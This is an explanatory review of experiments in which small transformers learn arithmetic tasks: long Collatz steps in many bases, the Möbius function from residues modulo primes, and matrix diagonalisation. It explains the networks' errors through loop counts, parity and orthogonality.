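The answer to a long Collatz step is always odd. In an even base, a network only has to end its answer with an odd digit to make it odd, and the networks nearly always did. In an odd base, the last digit doesn't determine whether a number is odd. In base 27, 88 per cent of the wrong answers were even, compared with the half or so that one might expect.

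In odd bases, about 70 per cent of the wrong answers are exactly 2, 4 or 8 times the right answer, as if the network had halved too few times. For n = 13, the right answer is 5, which is 20 halved twice, but a network that has learned only k′ = 1 halves 20 once and outputs 10.

The base-27 network could handle up to three halvings when k was 1, two when k was 2, and one when k was 3 or 4. If an input needed more, the network answered as if the input needed only the maximum learned for that k. For example, when k was 1 and the input needed six halvings (k′ = 6), the network gave 8 times the right answer. This rule predicted the exact wrong answer for 99 per cent of the inputs to which it applied.

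We can also calculate how often these errors should occur. Inputs with k up to 4 make up 93.75 per cent of the total, and the base-27 network should get 71.875 per cent right. The difference, 21.9 per cent, should be answers that are too large by a power of 2. The same calculation works for the other odd bases in the first table.

| Base | Largest k learned | Expected share of answers off by a power of 2 (%) | Measured share (%) |
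|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| 11 | 2 | 37.5 | 37.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| 27 | 4 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| 9 | 5 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

In even bases, the same miscounting produces different errors. Of 10,675 errors in base 26, only 328 were off by a factor that was an exact power of 2. Every answer in the training data ended in an odd digit, and so did the network's answers, even when its miscount should have produced an even number. In 56 per cent of the errors, it gave an odd number very close to 2, 4 or 8 times the right answer, usually 1, 13 or 169 above or below that multiple. In base 38, the usual differences were 1, 19 and 361.

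These differences may come from carrying. Gomezjurado Gonzalez explains that in an even base B, each digit of n/2 is half the corresponding digit of n, rounded down, plus B/2 if the digit to its left is odd. A mistaken carry into the last digit would change a base-26 answer by 13. A difference of 169 could come from a digit two places further left, since 169 is 26² halved twice.

Another 2,322 of the wrong answers in base 26 were about 26 times smaller than this, because the network left off the last digit. Including these, miscounted halvings explain about 80 per cent of the errors in base 26.

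### Too few passes through the first loop

Inputs whose k is larger than any the network has learned produce ratios near 2/3. The number 47, for example, goes through 71, 107 and 161 to 242, and one halving gives 121, so k = 4 and k′ = 1. A network that has learned k only up to 3 produces an output as if the first loop had stopped at 161. Half of 161 is 80.5, about two-thirds of 121. The output has to be a whole number, so it is one close to 80.5.

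Each missing pass multiplies the answer by about 2/3, and each missing halving doubles it. On these inputs the network usually answers as if k were the largest value it has learned and k′ were 1. This pattern accounts for 82 per cent of such errors in base 26 and 92 per cent in base 27. Most of the others also fit a wrong choice of k and k′.

About half of these rounded answers are even, which completes the explanation of the even answers in base 27. Inputs with k above 4 make up 6.25 per cent of the total, so they should add about 3.1 percentage points to the 21.9 per cent from missing halvings. This predicts about 25,000 even answers in 100,000, and Charton and Narayanan counted 25,082.

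### One binary digit at a time

Charton and Narayanan combine these patterns into one rule. At any point in training, the network has learned values of k up to some maximum and, for each such k, values of k′ up to some maximum. It answers correctly when k and k′ are both within these limits. When only k′ is too large, it uses the largest k′ it has learned for that k. When k is too large, it uses the largest k it has learned, with k′ = 1. The rule covers more than 99 per cent of the answers when k is within the limit, and 85 to 95 per cent when it is not.

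The limits follow a simple pattern, because at each step the network begins to distinguish one more binary digit, counting from the right. Every input ends in 1, so at first the network uses the pair (1, 1) for all of them. With two digits, it uses (1, 1) for numbers ending in 01 and (2, 1) for numbers ending in 11. With three digits, it treats inputs as follows:

| Last three binary digits | Loop lengths that fit | Pair the network uses |
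|---|---|---|
| 001 | k = 1, k′ = 1 | (1, 1) |
| 101 | k = 1, k′ at least 2 | (1, 2) |
| 011 | k = 2, any k′ | (2, 1) |
| 111 | k at least 3, any k′ | (3, 1) |

In every row, the network uses the most common pair that fits. A network that made the best guess from only the residue of n modulo 2^s would produce the same right and wrong answers. The GCD networks similarly gave each group of input pairs its most frequent answer.

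This also explains the order of learning, which frequency alone cannot explain. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally common, but networks learn (2, 1) first. Two binary digits are enough to show that k is at least 2, while telling the endings 1101 and 001 apart takes a third. The pair (3, 1) is only half as common as (1, 2), yet networks learn the two together because both depend on that third digit.

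Charton and Narayanan also trained networks on the first loop alone, where the answer for 13 would be 20. A network that distinguishes s binary digits should then reach an accuracy of 1 − 1/2^s, or 50, 75, 87.5 per cent and so on. The measured accuracies clustered at these values. The base-13 network, with 50.5 per cent accuracy, answered (3n + 1)/2 for almost every input, as if k were always 1. Networks with 75 per cent accuracy, such as the one in base 21, gave that answer when k was 1 and gave (9n + 5)/4, the correct answer for k = 2, for all other inputs.

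### Near misses in the best bases

The best networks make a different kind of error. The base-24 network made 243 errors in 100,000, mostly on inputs with a large k. It was right on 43 per cent of inputs with k = 10 and on none with k of 11 or more. In 84 per cent of its errors, the answer was within 1 per cent of the right one. Missing one pass through the first loop would have made the answer a third too small, and missing one halving would have doubled it.

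In one case the correct answer in base 24 was 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 3, 20, 2, 20, 1, and the network gave 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 8, 8, 2, 20, 1. The first five digits and the last three are right, and the network's answer is off by about one part in nine million. Only two inputs below a trillion lead to this correct answer, one with k = 9 and one with k = 10, so the task was to multiply a 12-digit number by at least (3/2)⁹. The network seems to have found the right loop lengths and made a mistake in the middle of the multiplication.

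Charton and Narayanan conclude that the loops, not the arithmetic, limit what networks can learn. The results in the weaker bases fit this conclusion, but these near misses suggest the opposite. When Charton and Narayanan trained separate networks to predict only the loop lengths, k and k′, the base-32 network got every answer right and the base-24 network got 99.98 per cent right. Finding the loop lengths is therefore the easy part in these bases. The same is true in base 2, where the loop-length network was also perfect but the full-step network reached only about 98 per cent.

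### The case for black-box experiments

Charton and Narayanan offer the study as an example of input-output analysis guided by the mathematics of a task. The clusters of ratios at 2 and 2/3 suggested that the network was miscounting loops, and Charton and Narayanan could check this on every test input because they knew k and k′ for each one.

They give several reasons why mathematical tasks suit the method. Every answer is either right or wrong, whereas the data sets used to evaluate language models often contain mistakes. Researchers can generate as many examples as they need, control how common each kind is and make sure the test inputs are new. They can also use theory to find simpler versions of a task, such as the first loop alone. The experiments need little computing power, and each ran within a few hours on one machine with an outdated graphics processor.

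Charton and Narayanan also contrast their networks with large language models, which often give irrelevant answers when they fail. Their networks' wrong answers were close to the right one or off by a predictable factor, much like the nearly correct answers that earlier networks gave to matrix problems. Charton and Narayanan suggest the reason may be that these networks were trained only on true examples.

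### Is this a full account of the algorithm?

According to its abstract, the paper gives "a full account of the algorithms learned by the models". The rule accounts for nearly all the answers, but more than one algorithm could produce them. A network might compute k and k′ and put them into the general formula, or it might sort inputs by binary ending and apply a separate multiplication to each class, without representing k or k′.

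Charton and Narayanan lean towards the general formula, because a network gets nearly all of a new class right as soon as it recognises the class. This is weak evidence, since an answer counts as right only when every digit is right, and accuracy would therefore not show gradual improvement in the network's multiplication.

Reporting k and k′ was usually harder for the networks than computing the whole step, the opposite of what one would expect if they worked out k and k′ first. Networks whose base was a power of 2 reported both numbers perfectly, but in bases 30 and 46 accuracy was 56 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the full step. In odd bases, the networks output k = 1 and k′ = 1 for every input, and their accuracy never exceeded 25 per cent.

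Charton and Narayanan think the network gets stuck on this easy answer. That answer gets at least one of the two numbers right in 75 per cent of cases, so small changes to the weights bring little improvement. When the network has to compute the full step, it has no such easy answer. If they are right, the failure results from how the networks were trained and does not show whether the full-step networks compute k and k′ internally.

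The rule also doesn't explain what happens when the training data changes. Charton and Narayanan made large values of k more common, either by making all values from 1 to 16 equally likely or by giving each k a probability proportional to 1/k. A similar change had greatly helped the GCD networks, but here the accuracy of every odd-base network fell to between 0 and 1.3 per cent. Even-base networks still learned. When all values of k were equally likely, accuracy rose to 100 per cent for base 24 but fell from 89.5 to 49.3 per cent for base 50.

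When the probability of k is proportional to 1/k, the pair (1, 1) is still the most common. An odd-base network that used this pair for every input would have scored 25 per cent on the ordinary test set. The networks did not manage even this, and the published accuracies do not show whether they chose the wrong loop lengths or failed at the arithmetic.

### How can an odd-base network find binary digits?

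The largest gap concerns the odd bases. In his slides, Charton lists as a mystery how a base-27 network learns residues modulo 8 or 16. In an even base, the last few digits of a number contain its last few binary digits. In base 27, every digit matters. The powers of 27 leave remainders 1, 3, 1, 3, … when divided by 8, so the residue of n modulo 8 is that of

d₀ + 3d₁ + d₂ + 3d₃ + …,

where d₀ is the last digit. Numbers below a trillion have up to nine digits in base 27, and changing any one of them by 1 changes the result. Charton and Narayanan note that transformers have trouble learning weighted sums of this kind.

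Parity is a simpler problem of the same type. The task is to determine whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. (In an odd base, a number is odd exactly when it has an odd number of odd digits.) In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer cannot solve parity in general, and they constructed a four-layer transformer that can. The Collatz networks had four layers for reading the input and one for writing the answer, so this result does not suggest that they were too shallow. But training may not find suitable weights even when they exist.

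Charton and Narayanan tested one possible explanation, that the networks first convert the input to binary. They trained 108 networks to convert numbers from one base to another, and only eight reached 98 per cent accuracy. Six of these converted from base 4 to base 2, 8 or 32, and two from base 12 to base 24. Almost all the others scored below 0.2 per cent. Charton and Narayanan take this to refute the explanation.

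The result makes it unlikely that the networks do a full conversion, but their answers don't require one. A number near a trillion has 40 binary digits, and a conversion counts as correct only if every digit is right. The base-27 network's answers require only the last four binary digits. Darade and Thorat's networks learned to find a single digit of a number in another base, although only for numbers below 1,000. When Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention routes that could carry out most of the computation, they found that information about the number, the base and the digit position travelled mostly separately until it reached the output. A network can therefore extract such a digit without first computing the intermediate results of the textbook formula.

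Only three odd bases, 9, 17 and 33, exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in both of Charton and Narayanan's sets of results. Each is one more than a power of 2. By the rule behind casting out nines, a number in base 33 has the same residue modulo 32 as the sum of its digits, and the same is true of base 17 modulo 16 and base 9 modulo 8. Odd-base networks may therefore be adding up digits, which is easiest when every digit has weight 1. This cannot be the whole explanation. The base-9 network distinguished residues modulo 32, for which plain digit sums are not enough, and base 49 has the same advantage modulo 16 as base 17 but reached only about 72 per cent.

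### A follow-up that looks inside

Gomezjurado Gonzalez examined networks trained on a simpler task, a single Collatz step, which takes n to n/2 if n is even and to 3n + 1 if n is odd, for numbers up to 10,000. An encoder reads the digits of n, and a decoder writes the answer. After 2,000 training steps with numbers in base 8, a linear probe of the encoder could tell odd numbers from even ones with 99.7 per cent accuracy, but only 38 per cent of the network's answers were right. Gomezjurado Gonzalez concludes that the encoder learns the arithmetic early and that the decoder takes much longer to learn to use it.

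The probe adds little support for this, because the last digit in base 8 already shows whether a number is odd. Ablation gives better evidence that the network uses this information. Removing the direction in the encoder's activations that separates odd from even numbers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points at step 18,000. By step 22,000, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the network no longer depended on that one direction.

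Gomezjurado Gonzalez also kept a fully trained encoder fixed and retrained the decoder from an early stage. This network reached 97.6 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent when the two parts were trained together. Two repetitions with different random training data did not confirm the advantage. The retrained decoders mostly improved sooner, but they ended at 62.0 and 95.9 per cent, compared with 94.4 and 96.4 per cent when both parts were trained together.

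The follow-up also compared 15 bases. Base 24 was again among the best, with 99.8 per cent accuracy, while base 3 reached 45.8 per cent and the base-2 network's accuracy fell to zero during training. Bases 9 and 27 both reached about 92 per cent, so those networks could usually tell odd numbers from even ones, even though the last digit alone does not show this in an odd base. They had to combine at most five digits in base 9 and three in base 27, far fewer than in the long Collatz step. Gomezjurado Gonzalez used probes only in base 8, where the last binary digits are easy to find, and did not look inside the odd-base networks.

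## The Möbius function: a plausible explanation that failed

Greatest common divisors and Collatz steps have fast algorithms, but no known algorithm computes the *Möbius function*, μ(n), much faster than factoring n into primes, which is slow when n is large. A network that predicted μ(n) from information that is easier to obtain might therefore lead mathematicians to something new. One set of networks did far better than the obvious baseline, but the first explanation for their success was wrong.

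If the square of some prime divides n, then μ(n) = 0. Otherwise n is called *squarefree*, and μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(6) = 1 because 6 = 2 × 3, μ(30) = −1 because 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, and μ(12) = 0 because 2² divides 12. Squaring removes the sign, so μ²(n) is 1 when n is squarefree and 0 when it is not.

A random integer is squarefree with probability 6/π², or 60.79 per cent, and μ takes the values 1 and −1 about equally often. Always answering 1 for μ² is therefore right 60.79 per cent of the time, and always answering 0 for μ is right 39.21 per cent.

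### Hiding the squares

A network that receives n in the ordinary way can easily improve on this, because most numbers with a square factor have a small one. Answering 0 when 4, 9 or 25 divides n, and 1 otherwise, gives the right value of μ² about 96.8 per cent of the time. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, notes that ordinary networks slowly learn such checks. He paraphrases the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who described the likely result as "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding".

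To see whether a network could learn anything else, Lowry-Duda chose an encoding that does not directly show whether n is divisible by the square of a prime. His networks received the residues of n modulo the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. The number 25 becomes 1, 1, 0, 4, 3 and so on, because it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2 or 3, 0 when divided by 5, 4 when divided by 7 and 3 when divided by 11. The 0 shows that the number is divisible by 5 but does not show whether it is divisible by 25.

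He drew two million integers between 2 and 10¹³ and trained four-layer transformers, each with about ten million weights, to output μ(n) or μ²(n). Within 200,000 training examples, the μ² network was right on 70.64 per cent of the test numbers and the μ network on 50.98 per cent. Training them for much longer did not improve accuracy.

The μ network beat the baseline only because it could often recognise when μ(n) = 0. It identified 6,688 of the 7,852 such numbers in the test set, but it chose between 1 and −1 with no consistent pattern. Lowry-Duda also trained networks on squarefree numbers alone, and their accuracy was again about 50 per cent. The similarity is a coincidence, because 50 per cent is well above the baseline when there are three possible answers but is what random guessing gives when there are two.

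### Does the network reconstruct n?

The Chinese Remainder Theorem is a natural explanation for how a network could detect square factors in this encoding. According to the theorem, the residues of n modulo several distinct primes determine n if n is smaller than the product of those primes. For example, the only number below 30 that leaves remainders 0, 1 and 3 when divided by 2, 3 and 5 is 28. For numbers up to 10¹³, the first 13 primes are enough. A network that could recover n, even roughly, might then test it for square factors.

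It is hard to see how else a network could determine for certain whether 4 divides n. Adding the product of all 100 primes to n leaves every residue unchanged but changes the remainder modulo 4. The residues therefore determine whether 4 divides n only when combined with the bound that n is at most 10¹³.

Lowry-Duda tested the explanation by training similar networks on five related tasks.

| Residues in the input | Required output | Result |
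|---|---|---|
| First 10 primes | n itself | Complete failure |
| First 100 primes | Whether n is in the lower half of the range up to 10¹³ | No better than chance |
| First 100 primes | n modulo 4 | Poor |
| First 100 primes except 3 | n modulo 3 | No better than chance |
| Second 100 primes (547 to 1223) | μ²(n) | No better than chance |

The first four results are indirect evidence because they concern new networks with different outputs, like the ones Charton and Narayanan trained to output loop lengths. The last result is stronger evidence because a network that reconstructed n should have done about as well with the second hundred primes, which also determine n, as with the first hundred.

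### Two residues are nearly enough

Since the first hundred primes worked and the second hundred did not, Lowry-Duda asked which primes mattered. He trained a network on only the residues modulo 2 and 3, and it reached 70.1 per cent. These two residues divide the numbers up to 10¹³ into six classes, each with more than a trillion members, so this network could not have reconstructed n.

Parity alone explains the result. Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number, since it can contain the factor 2 only once. The even squarefree numbers up to X therefore correspond to the odd ones up to X/2, and there are about half as many of those as there are up to X. So two-thirds of squarefree numbers are odd and one-third are even. Because half of all integers are even,

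P(squarefree, if n is even) = (1/3 × 6/π²) / (1/2) ≈ 0.405

P(squarefree, if n is odd) = (2/3 × 6/π²) / (1/2) ≈ 0.811.

A rule that answers 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers is right for 59.5 per cent of even numbers and 81.1 per cent of odd numbers, or 70.26 per cent overall. Also using the residue modulo 3 doesn't improve this. An odd multiple of 3 is still more likely than not to be squarefree (probability 0.61), and an even number that is not a multiple of 3 is still less likely than not to be (probability 0.46), so the best answer depends only on parity.

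Lowry-Duda also gives a general formula for the probability that n is squarefree when certain primes p divide it and certain primes q do not. The printed version has a slip. The factor for each dividing prime should be p/(p + 1), not 1/(p + 1), which makes the formula

(6/π²) × ∏ p/(p + 1) × ∏ q²/(q² − 1).

If 2 is the only prime considered and it divides n, this gives 0.405, as above, while the printed version gives 0.203.

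The larger primes seldom change the best answer. An odd number becomes more likely than not to have a square factor if 3, 5 and 7 all divide it, but only one number in 210 is of this kind. According to Lowry-Duda, the best strategy based on divisibility by the first 25 primes is right 70.34 per cent of the time, barely better than parity. The network's 70.64 per cent is consistent with this, since chance alone shifts a score on 20,000 test numbers by about 0.3 points. (The paper says that there were 200,000 test numbers, but its published counts add up to 20,000.)

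The formula also explains why the second hundred primes did not help. If 547 divides n, the probability that n is squarefree drops only from 0.608 to 0.607. No number up to 10¹³ has more than four prime factors this large, so the probability stays above one half and the best answer is always 1. Even a network that had learned these probabilities perfectly would have scored no better than one that always answered 1.

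This shows that parity could account for the original network's score, but not that the network used it. *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory* (Lowry-Duda, 2026) describes an experiment that gives more direct evidence. Lowry-Duda scrambled some of the residues in the inputs to a trained network, and accuracy hardly changed as long as the residues modulo 2, 3 and 5 stayed intact. The experiment ablates the inputs, so it requires no retraining or knowledge of the weights.

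### The totals agree but the errors do not

A rule can predict a network's accuracy without predicting its answers. Lowry-Duda published how many numbers of each kind the μ² network recognised, so we can compare the network with the parity rule, which his paper does not do. We calculated the last column below, which shows what the rule would recognise among 20,000 random numbers.

| Kind of number | In the test set | Recognised by the network | Expected from the parity rule |
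|---|---|---|---|
| Not squarefree | 7,836 | 4,654 | 5,947 |
| Squarefree | 12,164 | 9,473 | 8,106 |
| Total | 20,000 | 14,127 | 14,053 |

The totals differ by less than 1 per cent, but the counts in each of the first two rows differ by more than a thousand, which is far too many to be due to chance. The network answered "not squarefree" only 7,345 times, whereas the parity rule would do so about 10,000 times. The network must therefore have called at least about 2,600 even numbers squarefree, so it does not follow the bare parity rule.

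One possible reason is that many even numbers are about as likely to be squarefree as not. If no other small prime divides an even number, its only likely square factor is 4, which divides half of all even numbers. For even numbers not divisible by 3 or 5, the corrected formula gives a 0.475 probability of being squarefree, and this approaches 0.5 as we rule out more primes. Training therefore pushes the network only weakly toward either answer for these numbers.

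The counts fit this explanation. If the network called every odd number squarefree, it also did so for about 2,655 even numbers, and about half of those were squarefree. If the explanation is right, the scrambling experiment cannot show whether the network uses the larger primes, because changing answers that are right only about half the time would hardly affect accuracy, even if thousands of them changed. Counting the changed answers would be a better test, as would sorting the answers by parity and smallest odd prime factor.

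For μ itself, the residue modulo 3 does matter. An odd multiple of 3 has μ(n) = 0 with probability 0.39, compared with 0.30 for each of the other two values, so 0 is the best guess. The parity rule would correctly label about 5,950 zeros in the test set and score 50 per cent. Answering 0 for multiples of 3 as well would raise these figures to about 7,250 and 51.5 per cent. The μ network falls between the two, with 6,688 zeros and a score of 50.98 per cent.

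### Predicting is not computing

Lowry-Duda attributes the false start to a difference in perspective. The mathematicians he discussed the networks with tended to think of algorithms that compute μ(n) from the residues of n, but training rewards a network for answers that are likely to be right, however it reaches them. The explanation that worked was a fact about how squarefree numbers are distributed, and it doesn't involve computing μ.

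In the GCD and Collatz studies, the groups of inputs were often narrow enough that the most common answer was right nearly every time, so the pattern looked like part of an exact algorithm. Even and odd numbers are much broader groups, and each contains many squarefree and many non-squarefree numbers. Lowry-Duda compares his encoding to Charton's, since it amounts to giving the last digit of n in 100 bases.

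A researcher can guard against this mistake by calculating the best accuracy that each simple property of the input allows before considering more elaborate algorithms. Here the calculation for parity takes a few lines, and parity accounts for almost all of the network's success. Only accuracy beyond that level would need further explanation.

Lowry-Duda calls small transformers "one-sided oracles" because their successes are easier to interpret than their failures. If a network predicts a quantity better than chance on new inputs, the inputs must contain some information about it. If it fails, the information may be missing, but the network may also be too small or the training data too limited. In this study the information was present, since the 100 residues determine n and therefore μ(n), but the network still could not distinguish 1 from −1.

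Some transformers can learn to factor numbers of this size. In *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on semiprimes (products of two primes) paired with their factors. The transformers learned to propose likely factors, and a search guided by these proposals factored numbers of up to 68 binary digits, compared with at most 44 for Lowry-Duda's numbers.

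The two tasks differ in ways that may matter. A program can check a proposed factor by division, but nobody knows a quick way to check a proposed value of μ. Also, μ(n) = 1 for every product of two different primes, so success on semiprimes doesn't show that a network can tell μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1. Still, the result shows how much a failure can depend on the encoding, the training method and the required output.

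### What theorems establish about learning μ

Number theorists have long expected the signs of μ to behave like coin flips. One way to make this precise is to take an easily computed function f, average μ(n)f(n) over all n up to N, and ask whether the average tends to 0 as N grows. If it does, any help f gives in predicting μ vanishes in the limit.

*Möbius-Pseudorandomness for Algebraic Circuits* (Kalai, Kumar and Volk, 2026) reviews the functions for which mathematicians have proved this. Ben Green proved it for small circuits of fixed depth that combine the binary digits of n using AND, OR and NOT. Kalai and colleagues prove it for certain polynomials in the binary digits, including those that take few multiplications to compute. The question remains open for circuits like Green's that can also count modulo a fixed prime. Green's theorem does not cover transformers in general, because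 his circuits cannot compute the parity of a long sequence, while the four-layer transformer that Kozachinskiy and Steifer constructed can.

Kalai and colleagues also state a much stronger conjecture, that the average tends to 0 for every f computable in polynomial time. This would imply that no fast factoring algorithm exists. Peter Sarnak, who raised the question, expected the conjecture to be false because he believes such algorithms exist.

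These results concern functions that someone might write down, whereas Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proves limits on what particular training methods can learn. The theorems cover integers encoded either as residues modulo many primes or as digits in a fixed prime base. Each residue or digit becomes a point on a circle, so 0, 1 and 2 modulo 3 become three equally spaced points.

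The argument for residues goes roughly as follows:

1. Adding a fixed number to n rotates each of its points by a fixed angle. Pozdnyakov assumes that the training method has no preferred direction, so rotating all the training inputs does not change how well it learns. This property is called *equivariance*.
2. A method that can learn μ(n) must then be equally able to learn every shifted copy, such as μ(n + 1) or μ(n + 2), with the sequence wrapping round at the end.
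3. No single function correlates noticeably with more than a small share of these copies. Pozdnyakov measures this by the largest Fourier component of μ, which a theorem of Harold Davenport from 1937 shows to be very small.
4. Each training step therefore reveals almost nothing about which copy is the target, and a small amount of noise hides what little it reveals.

One theorem applies this to fully connected networks of any width and depth, trained by gradient descent (repeated small changes to the weights that reduce the error) with added noise. If the number of steps and the precision of each step grow no faster than some power of the number of inputs, the probability that the trained network approximates μ noticeably better than always answering 0 approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. Pozdnyakov proves similar limits for kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features,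 and for algorithms that learn only from how strongly chosen functions correlate with μ.

The theorem is consistent with the networks' success at finding squares. Error in the theorem is the squared difference from μ(n), and a network that can detect that n is squarefree but cannot determine the sign of μ(n) still minimises that error by outputting 0. Pozdnyakov concludes that such networks may learn to detect squarefree numbers but not the sign, as in Lowry-Duda's experiments.

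But the theorem does not cover the transformers in those experiments. They represent residues as tokens with learned embeddings, not as fixed points on a circle, and they learn from small random batches of examples. Pozdnyakov notes that such a transformer can break all the assumptions, though he still expects that it could not meaningfully learn μ. The theorems also hold only for sufficiently large inputs and do not specify how large, so they don't establish anything about numbers up to 10¹³.

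Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026) prove in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory* that any training method guaranteed to learn every function in a certain large class containing μ needs a number of examples proportional to the size of the range. They acknowledge that this result is about the whole class. A method designed for μ alone could factor n and would need no examples.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude, also bears on these limits. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof by computer and certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on the sum of μ(n) for n up to N: for every ε > 0, the sum grows no faster than N^(1/2 + ε), as expected of coin flips. The bound does not by itself make μ hard to predict, since the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1,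 … has even smaller sums and is entirely predictable.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that the proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. This result matters more for learning. Pozdnyakov had noted that the generalised hypothesis would improve the bounds, and the improvements now hold unconditionally. With residues as inputs, Davenport's theorem shows that the kernel methods need more examples than any fixed power of log X to learn anything substantial about μ on numbers below X. Putting the stronger bound into Pozdnyakov's formula raises this to roughly √X.

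### The challenge to tell 1 from −1

Lowry-Duda ended his 2025 paper with a challenge to train a model that distinguishes μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1 with probability above 51 per cent, using inputs computable in time polynomial in log n. No one appears to have announced such a model by December 2026. Lowry-Duda's talk in February 2026 did not report one, and Pozdnyakov's paper that April described transformers as struggling to do better than guessing.

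As worded, however, the challenge is easy for numbers of the size in his experiments. A computer can quickly divide out the first 100 primes and test whether what remains is prime. If the original number is squarefree and what remains is 1 or a prime, counting the prime factors gives μ(n). By a rough calculation, this method determines μ(n) for about half of the squarefree numbers up to 10¹³. A model that received the count and the result of the primality test could therefore be correct on about three-quarters of them by guessing the rest.

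The challenge becomes difficult when n can grow without limit, because the share of numbers this method settles shrinks towards zero. A single polynomial-time method that stayed above 51 per cent at every size would refute the strong conjecture that Kalai and colleagues state.

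## Matrix problems: properties that hold even in wrong answers

The answer to a matrix problem consists of many real numbers, which a network can only approximate. Mathematically, these numbers must satisfy several conditions, so a wrong answer may satisfy some and break others. *What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022) used this to explain how transformers fail at two matrix problems. It is an early statement of the idea behind Charton's three rules for greatest common divisors, which came a year later. Charton and Narayanan cite the 2022 paper as a forerunner of their Collatz study, whose best networks also gave wrong answers very close to the right ones.

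### Eigenvalues and orthogonal matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It simply multiplies vectors along these two directions by 3 and 1, respectively. These factors are its *eigenvalues*, and the directions are its *eigenvectors*. This matrix is symmetric, meaning its entries mirror each other across the diagonal. By the spectral theorem, every symmetric n×n matrix of real numbers has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

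Diagonalising a symmetric matrix M means finding its eigenvalues and a matrix H whose columns are perpendicular eigenvectors of length one. The product HᵀMH, where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged, then has the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of H are also perpendicular and of length one. A matrix with these properties is called *orthogonal*, and it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them.

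The *condition number* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. It is 1 for an orthogonal matrix and large for a matrix that stretches some directions far more than others.

### What the wrong answers get right

Charton trained a transformer to diagonalise symmetric 5×5 matrices with random entries between −10 and 10. The transformer wrote each number as a sign, three significant digits and a power of ten. He counted an answer as correct if HᵀMH was within 5 per cent of the diagonal matrix of predicted eigenvalues. He tested this network on 50,000 new matrices, then looked at a half-trained network and one for 6×6 matrices.

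| Network | Correct answers (%) | Eigenvalues within 1% (%) | All row and column lengths within 1% of one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| 5×5, half-trained | 70 | 99.6 | 96.7 |
| 6×6 | 43 | 99.6 | 93.1 |

The 6×6 network got more than half of its answers wrong but nearly always found the eigenvalues. The table shows that at least 98 per cent of each network's failures had eigenvalues within 1 per cent of the correct values, even if every answer with less accurate eigenvalues was a failure. By the same reasoning, at least 86 per cent of the failures had rows and columns of the right length.

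The failures usually lacked orthogonality. In 99.5 per cent of the 5×5 network's correct answers, all the angles that Charton measured between neighbouring rows and columns were within 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) of a right angle. In 90 per cent of its failures, at least one angle was further off than that.

The condition number of H combines these angles into one number, which I will write as c(H). It averaged 1.01 for correct answers and 1.28 for failures. Predicting success whenever c(H) was below 1.045 gave the right verdict in 99.3 per cent of cases, compared with 92.0 per cent for always predicting success. (The rates that Charton gives separately for successes and failures, 99.94 and 96.7 per cent, would make it 99.7.)

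### Which properties did the network compute?

Charton concludes that the network learned deep mathematical properties of diagonalisation, and he titles this part of the paper "Learning the spectral theorem". The evidence differs between properties.

Every H in the training data had rows and columns of length one, so a network could learn to produce such matrices without using the input M. If it always answered with the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), every length and c(H) would be exactly 1, but nearly every answer would be wrong. Unit lengths in wrong answers show that the network learned the form of the answers.

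Eigenvalues are better evidence because they depend on the input, but a loose enough measure would still reward guessing. Charton (2021), in *Linear algebra with transformers*, noticed that matrices with independent random entries have fairly evenly spaced eigenvalues, so a network can estimate the largest ones from the training distribution alone. On 10×10 matrices, networks scored close to 100 per cent from the start of training on a measure that squares the errors, while their accuracy by the ordinary measure stayed very low. Such guessing would not put 99.9 per cent of answers within 1 per cent.

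A property can also depend on the input and still be much easier to compute than the answer. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, so a model can get their sum for a 5×5 matrix by adding five numbers. Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026), in *LinAlg-Bench*, asked ten large language models to find the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices without using tools, and nearly every answer was wrong. In 9 of 20 cases where a model made up eigenvalues, they still added up to the trace.

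One way to separate imitation from computation would be to shuffle the test set so that each answer H is paired with the wrong input M. The columns would still have length one, but the eigenvalues would no longer match. Only a property that the shuffling destroys can be evidence that the network used M.

### What lost orthogonality reveals

In an earlier paper, Charton found the same pattern in 10,000 test matrices and concluded that all failures occur in the sub-task of making the eigenvectors orthogonal. But the network may have no such sub-task, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are automatically orthogonal when its eigenvalues are all different. If a network gets four columns of H right and the fifth wrong, the fifth cannot be orthogonal to all the others. A loss of orthogonality may therefore show only that some eigenvector is wrong, not why.

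A single wrong sign can make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal without changing the lengths of its rows and columns. The matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) is orthogonal. Without the minus sign, its columns are only 16 degrees apart and its condition number is 7. Charton's figures do not show how many failures contain a wrong sign and how many are rough approximations throughout.

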